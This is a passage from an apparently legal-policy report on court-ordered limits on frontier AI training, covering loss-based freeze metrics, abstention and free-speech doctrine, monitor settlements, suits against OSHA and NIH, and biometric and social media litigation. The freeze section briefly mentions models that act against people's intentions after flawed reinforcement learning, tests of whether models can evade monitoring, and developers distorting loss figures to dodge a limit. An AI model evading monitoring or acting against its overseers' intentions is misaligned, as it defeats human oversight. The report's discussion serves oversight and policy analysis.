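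A freeze based on perplexity would forbid a company from training a model with lower perplexity than its best earlier one. This is attractive for a court because a technician can compute perplexity from a fixed set of text, and it has kept falling while many benchmarks have become too easy to be useful.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

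He objects first that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
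| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

If a judge had barred OpenAI from training models to a lower loss than GPT-4o's, the order would have blocked GPT-4.5 but done almost nothing to stop o3, the more capable model. Kaplan says loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

His second objection is that a company could easily cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, he thinks developers could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. This would be a particular problem in court, where the company being measured is trying to avoid contempt.

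Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. An order based on loss could therefore increase the danger that the plaintiff sued over. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

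Kaplan works for a defendant, so a judge should ask whether his company would benefit from a different measure. But the first objection rests partly on OpenAI's own figures, and others noticed the problem before he did. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A freeze at GPT-4's level would have blocked GPT-4.5 but otherwise barely restrained the company in that time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had predicted that regulation would become more complex once progress no longer came from pretraining alone.

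Mowshowitz also objects that scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens. This matters less for the nonprofits' order, which compares each company only with itself. The judge could specify the text and method and ask an expert to test both models.

A threshold based on training compute can miss frontier models. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI statutes. A plaintiff who wants to base a UCL claim on California's SB 53 should therefore first check that the statute covers the model.

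Kaplan would combine a capability score for finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors working inside the companies to verify the figures. This looks like the most workable approach, but an order with several measures gives the parties more to dispute. For a preliminary injunction, a judge could reasonably start with one capability index, a generous margin and an auditor who can test unreleased models.

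### Whether a judge should do a regulator's job

Even if the judge could define the freeze, she might decline to order it, because UCL remedies are discretionary. California courts also sometimes refuse to hear UCL claims that would require them to make complex policy or take over an agency's work, which is called judicial abstention. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a patient sued nursing homes for providing less than the 3.2 hours of daily nursing care per patient that a statute required. The court of appeal let the trial judge abstain because he would have had to work out which staff counted at each home and then supervise all the homes, which a state agency already did.

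The AI companies can argue that ordering a freeze is a much bigger policy decision than setting nursing hours. The nonprofits' best answer is *Klein v. Chevron* (2012), in which drivers complained that a gallon of warm petrol contains less energy than a cooler one. The trial judge abstained, but the court of appeal revived the claims, reasoning that abstention is generally appropriate only if there is another way to resolve the dispute. No agency can order a frontier AI company to stop training a model. Abstention is also a poor argument against the hacking claim, because judges routinely decide whether someone broke a criminal statute.

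The companies will probably also cite *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Eight states, New York City and three land trusts had sued five power companies, claiming that their carbon dioxide emissions were a public nuisance. They asked a federal court to cap the emissions, then lower the cap every year for at least a decade. The Supreme Court unanimously refused because Congress had given the EPA the power to regulate these emissions. Judges therefore could not set limits under federal common law, even if the EPA had not yet used that power. Justice Ginsburg added that judges can't commission studies or invite public comment on a rule, as an agency can.

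The ruling does not block the suit in San Francisco, because the nonprofits rely on state law and Congress has given no agency a comparable power over AI. But Ginsburg's practical point still applies, because a judge with a full calendar and two sets of paid experts is badly placed to decide how fast AI should advance. The argument for leaving that decision to officials would be much stronger if Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous work.

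The nonprofits can reply that judges restrained dangerous industries long before there were agencies to do it. In the 1880s, gold miners in California were washing away hillsides with jets of water, and the debris filled rivers and buried farms downstream. Edward Woodruff, a property owner in Marysville, sued the mining companies, and in 1884 federal judge Lorenzo Sawyer permanently barred them from dumping debris into the Yuba River and its tributaries. The ruling ended most of the industry. Sawyer let the companies ask him to change the order if they found a way to contain the debris, and in 1893 Congress created a commission to license mines that contained theirs.

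Judges have also set technical limits. Georgia sued two copper smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were killing its forests and crops. In 1915 the Supreme Court limited one of them to releasing 20 tons of sulphur a day in the growing season and 40 tons at other times, and appointed a scientist from Vanderbilt University to inspect the plant.

These cases show that a judge can halt an industrial practice without a regulator. But the harm in them was visible to everyone, in buried farms and dead trees. The nonprofits have similar evidence for the break-ins of 2026 and nothing comparable for a catastrophe. Sawyer's order is the better model for the nonprofits in one respect, because it specified what the miners had to achieve to get it lifted. The freeze the nonprofits want has no such clause.

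### Constitutional objections

AI companies would probably argue that an order against developing models restricts free speech, since software and research are forms of expression. Several courts have accepted that code can be speech. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. But it also held that a judge could ban people from posting the program if the ban protected trade secrets and burdened no more speech than necessary. A lower court later lifted the ban because the program was already widely available online.

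A freeze on training looks easier to defend than the ban in *Bunner*. Training a model means running many computers for weeks to produce a huge file of numbers that people use but hardly anyone reads. A judge could freeze training and still leave researchers free to publish papers and discuss their ideas. The companies would have a stronger case against an order that stopped them from publishing findings or, for a developer such as Meta, from posting a model for others to study.

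Courts are most suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens. In a rare exception in 1979, a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He feared that wrongly allowing publication could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that a judge may take the risk of catastrophe seriously even where speech is involved. It also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little when others have the same information. A similar objection to orders against US AI companies is that foreign developers could continue the same work.

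The companies may also object that a San Francisco judge would be controlling data centres in Tennessee. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs within the state, although most of the farms were in other states. An order that stopped a company from training models in another state would go further than a ban on sales in California, so the nonprofits would have a stronger case against conduct that the companies direct from California.

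### Settlements with an independent monitor

A settlement can avoid many of these problems. In *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a judge may approve an agreed order that gives plaintiffs more than they could have won at trial, as long as the order relates to the case and doesn't break the law. Because the company consents, the plaintiff needs much less proof.

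In *National Federation of the Blind v. Target*, the federation sued the retailer because blind customers couldn't use its website. In 2006 a federal judge let the case continue under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but only for parts of the site connected to Target's physical stores. Two years later Target agreed to make its website accessible, pay $6 million to members of the class and let the federation test the site for three years. The settlement gave the plaintiffs an expert monitor without requiring them to win the dispute over what the law covered.

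An AI company could agree to place an independent monitor inside its offices, with access to unreleased models, training records and security logs. The monitor could test each new model before the company used it for research, and the agreement could let the monitor update the tests as models improved. A judge who imposed a freeze after a trial would have trouble giving an outsider that much discretion. The monitor could also decide within days whether a model was "more capable", while a contempt hearing might take months. Hetzscholdt doubts that the nonprofits can get their freeze, but thinks the case strengthens the argument for mandatory independent audits.

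The redactions in METR's report suggest what such an agreement should cover. The company could keep trade secrets out of the public version of the monitor's report, but the monitor should be free to show the judge everything. The monitor also needs a fixed term and a budget that the company can't cut if it dislikes the findings.

No company has to accept these terms, and a company that expects to win on a demurrer has little reason to settle. A developer that did settle might want its obligations to start only when its rivals accepted the same ones. That condition would ease its fear of falling behind but also strengthen the subscribers' antitrust claim. A legally safer settlement would bind one company to security controls and monitoring, which it could carry out regardless of what its rivals did.

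## Lawsuits to make regulators act on technology risks

A plaintiff who doubts that a judge can write safety rules for an AI company can sue the government instead. If a statute requires an agency to set a limit or carry out a study and the agency has not done it, a court can order the agency to comply. The agency's experts, not the judge, then work out the details. Suits like these delayed the first outdoor tests of genetically engineered bacteria and led to stricter limits on two chemicals that cause cancer. But they depend on Congress having already required an agency to act.

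### Skipped steps and unreasonable delay

If an agency skips a step the law requires, such as studying a project's environmental effects before approving it, a person whom that step would have protected suffers a procedural injury. She need not prove that the step would have changed the decision, but she must have something of her own at stake, such as a house beside a planned dam, the example used in *Lujan*.

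In other cases the agency does not act at all. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". If Congress set a deadline, the plaintiff can point to it. If not, judges usually weigh factors that the D.C. Circuit listed in *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984). They consider how long the agency has taken and whom the delay hurts, and they tolerate less delay when it endangers health than when it only costs money. They also consider whether speeding up this action would delay more important ones, but they do not require the plaintiff to show bad faith.

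### Rifkin's suit over frost-resistant bacteria

Some bacteria on plants help frost form. In 1982 two scientists at the University of California, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, proposed treating crops with bacteria they had altered to lack this ability. They hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones. The university received federal money for genetic research, so it needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. NIH's advisers split seven to five over the first proposal, then unanimously backed a smaller version, which NIH approved in June 1983.

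Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of biotechnology, and his group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued that September with two environmental groups. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which the collider plaintiffs also used. NEPA requires an agency to prepare a detailed environmental impact statement before a major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency can first write a shorter environmental assessment to decide whether it needs the full statement.

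A federal judge stopped the experiment on May 18, 1984, about a week before it was due to begin. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld that order. The judges found that NIH had not seriously considered what would happen if the bacteria spread beyond the test plot, a kind of hazard NIH itself had identified in 1976. They did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. The record contained only one sentence on the subject, copied almost word for word from the scientists' proposal, which said that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The judges added that NIH could not avoid a study by saying that the effects were unknown, because uncertainty is one of the reasons to do one.

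NEPA binds only federal agencies, but the court could still restrain the university because the experiment could not lawfully start without a valid NIH approval. Private companies, by contrast, submitted experiments to NIH voluntarily, and the trial judge had refused to stop NIH from approving those experiments. The D.C. Circuit also lifted a ban on NIH approving other releases. It held that NIH must at least consider studying the whole programme of releases together, but left open whether NIH had to do so.

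A private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, then got ahead of the university when the EPA approved its test of similar bacteria in late 1985. Rifkin's group sued again, but in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) a federal judge held that the permit complied with pesticide law. Local opponents had more success, persuading Monterey County to block the company's test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. The EPA also fined the company $13,000 and temporarily suspended its permit for testing the bacteria outdoors without authorisation. A state judge halted the university's test in August 1986, and the university settled with its opponents by agreeing to prepare an environmental report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Potatoes Planted in 2nd Test of Altered Bacteria*.

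Both tests went ahead in April 1987, almost three years after the first injunction. A year later, none of the feared harm had appeared, but biotechnology companies had started consulting regulators and residents before applying for permits. Rifkin wanted a worldwide moratorium but got a delay and more scrutiny of later tests. Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the 1985 ruling but worried about this use of NEPA. He noted that the Foundation had not objected when NIH invited comments, and he warned that lawsuits could cripple a promising science by delaying it.

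### Ethylene oxide

Public Citizen, now one of the plaintiffs suing the AI companies, has won several suits over delays at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The first concerned ethylene oxide, a chemical hospitals use to sterilise equipment. OSHA's limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) predated the evidence that the chemical causes cancer. In August 1981 Public Citizen petitioned for an emergency limit of 1 ppm. OSHA refused, but conceded that the old limit might not protect workers enough and promised to write a new one by the ordinary procedure. It later estimated that it would finish in autumn 1984.

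A trial judge ordered OSHA to issue an emergency limit within 20 days. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Auchter* (1983), the D.C. Circuit thought this went too far. OSHA had estimated that average exposure in hospitals had already fallen to about 10 ppm, and the judges deferred to its view that this was not an emergency. But they held that three years was too long to wait when lives were at risk, and ordered OSHA to propose a rule within 30 days. OSHA (1984) adopted the 1 ppm limit, averaged over eight hours, that June. The order saved only a few months compared with OSHA's own schedule, although OSHA might well have missed that schedule without it.

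OSHA had also planned to limit short bursts of exposure. The White House budget office objected, mainly on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and OSHA dropped the limit. Public Citizen sued again, and in 1986 the court told OSHA to adopt a short-term limit or explain why workers did not need one. Many months later OSHA had not proposed a rule, so Public Citizen asked the court to hold the agency in contempt.

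In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Brock* (1987), the D.C. Circuit refused to hold OSHA in contempt for its delay in regulating short-term exposure to ethylene oxide, because it attributed the delay to inefficiency rather than bad faith. But it held OSHA to the agency's latest target date, March 1988, and required a progress report every 90 days. OSHA's *Ethylene Oxide* (1988), published on April 6, limited workers' exposure to an average of 5 ppm over any 15 minutes.

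### Hexavalent chromium

Workers can inhale hexavalent chromium when they plate metal or weld stainless steel. OSHA's limit of 52 micrograms per cubic metre of air came from a 1943 recommendation, which was meant to prevent damage to the nose and took no account of cancer. Public Citizen and a union petitioned for a far lower emergency limit in 1993. OSHA again refused to treat the matter as an emergency, but it agreed that the evidence of extra lung cancer was clear and expected to propose a rule by March 1995. A risk assessment it commissioned estimated that 45 years of exposure at the existing limit would cause between 88 and 342 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers.

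OSHA missed that date and nine others it had set itself. Public Citizen's first suit failed in 1998, because the judges accepted that the science was uncertain and that OSHA planned to propose a rule by September 1999. In 2000 a Johns Hopkins study, which had smoking data for most of the workers, confirmed the danger. The next year OSHA reclassified the rule as a "long-term action" with no date. At a hearing in November 2002, its lawyer admitted that a rule might take another 10 or 20 years, if it ever came.

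OSHA announced a month later that it would start work on the rule. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao* (2002), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against the agency anyway. The statute requires OSHA to protect workers as far as feasible "on the basis of the best available evidence", and the judges thought this virtually forbids waiting for certainty. They gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a timetable with a mediator's help.

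According to EHS Today's *OSHA Gets Extension to Publish Hex Chrome Rule*, the court then ordered OSHA to propose a rule by October 2004 and finalize it by January 18, 2006, but later gave the agency six more weeks because it had been responding to Hurricane Katrina. OSHA met the new deadline.

OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006) cut the limit to 5 micrograms, about a tenth of the old one but five times what OSHA had proposed in 2004. ISHN's *Critics of new OSHA hex chromium standard plan to sue again* gives an estimate that even at 5 micrograms, 10 to 45 of every 1,000 workers would die of lung cancer over a lifetime. Public Citizen sued again, and in 2009 it won a point about telling workers their exposure results. It lost on the limit because the court accepted that some industries could not meet a lower one. The courts could make OSHA decide on a limit, but they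 left most of the decision to the agency. Employers had until 2010 to install the necessary equipment, 17 years after the petition.

### What an AI plaintiff would lack

These plaintiffs won because each could name an agency and something the law required it to do. OSHA's earlier admission that its limits were inadequate also helped the plaintiffs who sued it.

| What the plaintiff needs | Engineered bacteria | Workplace chemicals | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
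|---|---|---|---|
| A responsible agency | NIH, which had to approve the experiment | OSHA, which sets exposure limits | None that must approve a model |
| A mandatory duty | Consider environmental effects first | Reduce significant risks as far as feasible | No general duty to make models safe |
| A deadline or required study | An environmental assessment before approval | No fixed date, but a duty to act within a reasonable time | None before training or release |
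| People with something at stake | People near the test site | Exposed workers | Clinics or others facing a specific threat |

The last requirement is the easiest for a plaintiff in an AI case to meet. An association of clinics could sue on Elena Ortiz's behalf if an agency had failed to take a step meant to protect medical records. She would still need evidence that the danger to her server was real.

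She would have trouble finding an agency to sue. Without a general AI safety statute, no federal agency in late 2026 had a duty to limit the risks of frontier models the way OSHA must limit the risks of chemicals. Some agencies have duties that cover particular uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, must review many medical devices that use AI before companies sell them, but that duty does not make it responsible for a general-purpose model that can break into a clinic's computers.

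Congress has occasionally set deadlines for AI policy too. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave the White House budget office 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies use AI, and the office took more than three years. A court could have ordered the office to act sooner, but the guidance concerned the government's own use of AI, not what companies may build.

An executive order is a weaker basis for these lawsuits than a statute. In 2023 President Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. Like most executive orders, this one stated that it created no rights that anyone could enforce in court, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House accord of September 2026 also gives plaintiffs no deadline to enforce.

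### Agencies that may act but do not have to

Even if Congress gave an agency power over frontier AI, private plaintiffs might not be able to make the agency use it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs that it had not approved for that purpose. The FDA declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, because the agency has to decide which cases deserve its limited staff. Congress can overcome the presumption by telling the agency when it must act. (Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, was also the defendant in Rifkin's case, but the two disputes had nothing else in common.)

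If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Secretary of Commerce declined to use its power to suspend dangerous work, Ortiz could prove that the risk was serious and still lose, because *Chaney* protects this kind of choice from judicial review.

A duty can also be too vague to enforce. A federal statute required the Bureau of Land Management to protect certain public land so that Congress could later preserve it as wilderness. Environmental groups sued because the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because a plaintiff who wants a court to compel action must identify a discrete step that the law requires the agency to take. This statute set a mandatory goal but let the bureau decide how to reach it.

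An exposure limit for a named chemical is a discrete step, so OSHA suits fit this rule better than the wilderness suit did. But OSHA could now argue more forcefully that its statute does not require a rule on any particular chemical by any particular date. Whether a court could enforce an AI safety statute would depend heavily on its wording. A court probably could not enforce an instruction to the Commerce Department to "ensure that frontier models are safe". If Congress instead told the department to publish containment rules for AI agents by January 1, 2028, and it missed the deadline, a plaintiff with standing could sue on January 2. The judge would order the department to issue rules, but the department could still choose weak ones, as it might under a president who favours rapid development.

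### Environmental review after *Seven County*

NEPA already applies to federal agencies, so a plaintiff might try to use it without waiting for Congress. She would first need a federal decision to challenge. A company that trains a model with its own money usually needs no federal approval, so it is in the same position as the private biotechnology firms rather than the university. But a company that builds a data centre on federal land needs the government's permission, and the plaintiff could argue that the agency must study the dangers of the models the company will train there.

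The Supreme Court made that argument much harder in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah to carry crude oil. The D.C. Circuit blocked it, partly because the board had not sufficiently studied the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA* that all eight justices who took part agreed that the board did not have to consider those effects. The majority also told judges to defer to agencies about how far a study should go. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* notes that an approval may now stand while the agency fixes an inadequate study.

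An agency could compare a data centre to the railway, and a model's later misuse to the drilling and refining. The comparison is imperfect because the company would train the model inside the building that the agency approved. But someone else would usually have to release or misuse the model before it hurt anyone. The plaintiff would also have to show an effect on the physical environment, as the Supreme Court required in a 1983 case about restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island. Air pollution from the data centre's turbines would meet that requirement, but the theft of a medical record would not.

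Rifkin's central argument might survive *Seven County*, because it concerned the direct effects of the experiment NIH had approved, and NIH had ignored the most obvious one. He would have more trouble getting the injunction, because the D.C. Circuit treated the lack of a proper study as an irreparable injury in itself, which has not been enough since the alfalfa case.

### Petitions to regulate AI

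Both of Public Citizen's OSHA campaigns began with a petition. Anyone may ask a federal agency to make a rule, and the agency must answer within a reasonable time. A petition sets the date from which a court can measure delay, and it may lead the agency to admit that a problem exists. Courts can also review a refusal to make a rule, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, although they defer heavily to the agency.

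The best-known efforts to make federal agencies regulate AI have been petitions and complaints rather than lawsuits. In February 2020 EPIC petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, for rules on the commercial use of AI. In March 2023 another group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. The FTC opened an investigation that summer but did not stop the releases. The group would have had difficulty suing the FTC over this, because under *Chaney* the agency can generally choose which companies to pursue.

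Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission in 2023 to clarify that its rules against misrepresenting a candidate cover deceptive AI-generated campaign material. In September 2024, the commission declined to write a new rule but issued guidance that the existing ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Public Citizen got part of what it wanted because Congress had already prohibited the conduct and put an agency in charge of enforcing the ban. A petition to limit the capabilities of frontier models would have neither advantage.

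## Biometric privacy and social media lawsuits against technology companies

A legislature can also ban a practice and let the people affected sue to enforce the ban, without relying on an agency. Illinois did this for fingerprints and face scans in 2008, and technology companies have since paid more than $1 billion to settle the resulting suits. People suing social media companies have mostly had to rely on general law, as people suing AI companies do. Some of these cases led to product changes, while others only cost the companies money. The result depended largely on who sued and what they could ask a judge to order.

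### The Illinois biometric statute

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act followed the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint. A shopper can replace a stolen card number but not a finger, and nobody knew who might buy the company's database. Under the act, a private company that collects fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the eye, hand or face must:

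- publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them
- tell each person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written consent
- not sell the data, and generally not disclose them without consent
- protect the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry

The act lets "any person aggrieved" by a violation sue. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, a plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or her actual loss if that is larger, plus legal fees and an injunction. The fixed sums matter because an unlawful scan rarely causes a measurable loss.

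In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach visited a Six Flags theme park on a school trip and gave a thumbprint to get his season pass. His mother, Stacy, sued because the print was taken without written consent. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Supreme Court Holds No Showing of Actual Harm Needed* explains that she did not claim Six Flags had lost or shared the print. An appeals court therefore ruled that her son was not "aggrieved".

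In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that the act gives people a right to control their biometric data, and that a company takes this right away when it ignores the required steps. The justices added that making people wait for further harm before suing would defeat a law meant to prevent harm that cannot be undone. Six Flags later settled for $36 million.

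A rule of this kind for AI would help Elena Ortiz, the clinic owner in Sacramento, mainly in state court, because *TransUnion* would still apply in federal court. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), the plaintiffs deliberately alleged only a violation of the Illinois act, with no further injury, and a federal appeals court sent their case back to state court for lack of standing. The same tactic backfired in *Muha*, but the *Thornley* claim could proceed in Illinois because *Rosenbach* does not require further injury.

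### Clearview, Facebook and the 2024 amendment

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the internet and built a search engine that identifies people by their faces. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several groups, including one that supports survivors of sexual violence, sued it in an Illinois court in May 2020. They asked for an injunction, not damages. A judge rejected Clearview's argument that the First Amendment protected its face scanning, and the parties settled in May 2022 on these main terms:

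- Clearview may not give most private companies and individuals access to its database, anywhere in the United States.
- For five years, it may not sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police.
- It must let Illinois residents block their faces from search results, and spend $50,000 advertising this option.
- It must stop giving individual police officers free trials without their employers' knowledge.

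The ban could apply nationwide because Clearview agreed to it. Under pressure, the company had already said in 2020 that it would cancel private companies' accounts, so the settlement partly made that change permanent. Clearview can still sell to police in other states, and the Illinois ban expires in May 2027.

Clearview could not afford a large payment to the class seeking damages, so in 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in the company's value. This means class members benefit financially if Clearview sells more face recognition.

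Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 because its face recognition, which suggested names for people in photographs, had analysed their faces without written consent. The class had perhaps seven million members, so the fixed damages could have reached $7 billion for negligence or $35 billion for recklessness. The Ninth Circuit found a concrete injury in 2019. Facebook, which could afford to pay, then offered $550 million, and raised this to $650 million after the trial judge questioned whether it was enough.

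The settlement, which the judge approved in February 2021, also required Facebook to turn face recognition off for users who had not opted in, and to delete class members' face templates unless they consented to keeping them. That November the company shut down the system worldwide and deleted more than a billion templates, citing public concern and unclear regulation. The lawsuit had made the feature expensive, but a 2019 Federal Trade Commission order had also restricted it. In October 2024 the company, now called Meta, began testing face recognition again, to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces.

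In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court greatly increased the damages that companies could face under the Illinois act. The hamburger chain White Castle had its workers scan a finger to see their pay records, and the court ruled, four to three, that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. A worker who scanned a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years would have 2,500 claims, worth $2.5 million even if the company was only negligent.

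The Illinois General Assembly responded in August 2024 with *Public Act 103-0769*, which limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company. Under that limit, the worker's $2.5 million claim would fall to $1,000. The act also lets companies obtain consent by electronic signature. It kept the existing duties, the fixed sums and the right to an injunction.

### *Lemmon v. Snap* and the private addiction suits

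People suing social media companies usually have no comparable statute, and for years Section 230 defeated many of their claims. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) showed a way around it. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed, and the car had reached 123 miles per hour. Two of the families alleged that Snap knew many users believed they would get a reward for going faster than 100 miles per hour.

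The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue for negligent design because they were not objecting to anything another user had posted, and Snap could have made its product safer without reviewing anyone's messages. The ruling did not order Snap to do anything, but the company removed the filter about six weeks later, saying hardly anyone used it. Snap had kept the filter through years of criticism and an earlier lawsuit, so the ruling probably influenced Snap's decision to remove it.

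Families then applied this reasoning to the design of whole platforms. They allege that endless feeds, automatic playback and constant notifications make children use the apps compulsively, and that the companies knew this and failed to warn them. A Los Angeles judge coordinates the cases in California's state courts, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also presided over Musk's suit, handles the federal cases in Oakland.

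In the first Los Angeles case to reach a jury, a young woman known as K.G.M. testified that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded her $6 million (AsiaOne, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and the companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

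An important issue on appeal is whether design can be separated from content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) called Meta "a terrible company" but urged readers to consider what they were cheering for. An endless feed of dull videos would addict few people, so a critic can argue that the harm came from the videos, which Section 230 covers. The families can reply that the companies chose how to deliver the videos. Chatbot plaintiffs need this distinction less, because a chatbot writes its own answers.

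The jury awarded K.G.M. money but did not order any changes to Instagram or YouTube. The second Los Angeles trial could not produce such an order either, because all four companies settled. Snap settled last, on November 2, 2026. Jury selection was already under way, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Meta's settlement terms with one of the two plaintiffs are secret, according to EconoTimes' *Snap Expected to Stand Alone in Los Angeles Teen Social Media Trial* (2026).

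### School districts

School districts are public bodies, but in these cases they sue much as private plaintiffs would, to recover what they spent helping students. The first district due for trial, Breathitt County in Kentucky, settled in May 2026 for about $27 million. Boninger (2026) obtained Google's part of the agreement through a public records request and analysed it in *Taken for a Googley Ride*. Google paid $2.01 million, the least of the four companies. In return, the district gave up future claims over students' use of a long list of Google products, including its Gemini chatbot for schools, and agreed to terms that tie it more closely to those products.

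A small district may have had little power to demand a redesign. But the release could weaken Google's incentive to make its products safer, since it no longer has to worry that this district will sue over future harms.

More than 1,600 school districts have sued, so a general settlement could achieve more than individual ones. Reuters' *YouTube Nears $3 Billion Settlement With US School Districts Over Addiction Claims* (2026) describes a proposed deal that includes safeguards for teenagers and requires a majority of districts to accept it. Until the terms are public, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards would change much.

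### Suits by states

States have obtained the broadest changes. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law thousands of times, and set penalties of $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta was also a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million to fund state programmes (Moon 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*).

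Biedscheid also ordered safety measures for users under 18, including a limit of 90 hours a month, hidden "like" counts and a ban on messages from adults they are not connected to. The time limit is fairly generous, at about three hours a day. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that Meta plans to appeal.

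The judge refused to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay because Meta's competitors would keep those features, putting Meta at a disadvantage. An AI company could make the same argument against a freeze that applied only to it.

Meta settled the larger state case on August 26, 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. It admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, which was with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL* reports that Gonzalez Rogers had called the states' proposed penalty of $1.4 trillion unreasonable and said Meta's proposal of $4 million was "not even a slap on the hand".

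Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta guaranteed $12 billion. Meta must also limit teenagers' use at night, hide "like" counts by default, offer a feed that does not use their personal data and check users' ages. The settlement does not restrict endless scrolling. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents. The auditor can report problems to the states, and Meta must plan a correction for any serious weakness. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding, and the public will probably not see the audits.

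Meta must pay about $5 billion more and tighten its own limits on teenagers if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day. An AI company that made such a deal with private plaintiffs would have a weaker defense against an antitrust claim than Meta, which made its promises to state governments.

### The cases compared

| Plaintiff | Injury | Legal basis | Court | Time to outcome | Money | Change in conduct |
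|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private:** Rosenbach | Thumbprint taken without written consent | Illinois biometric act | Illinois | 3 years to the ruling | $36 million in a later settlement | None ordered in the ruling |
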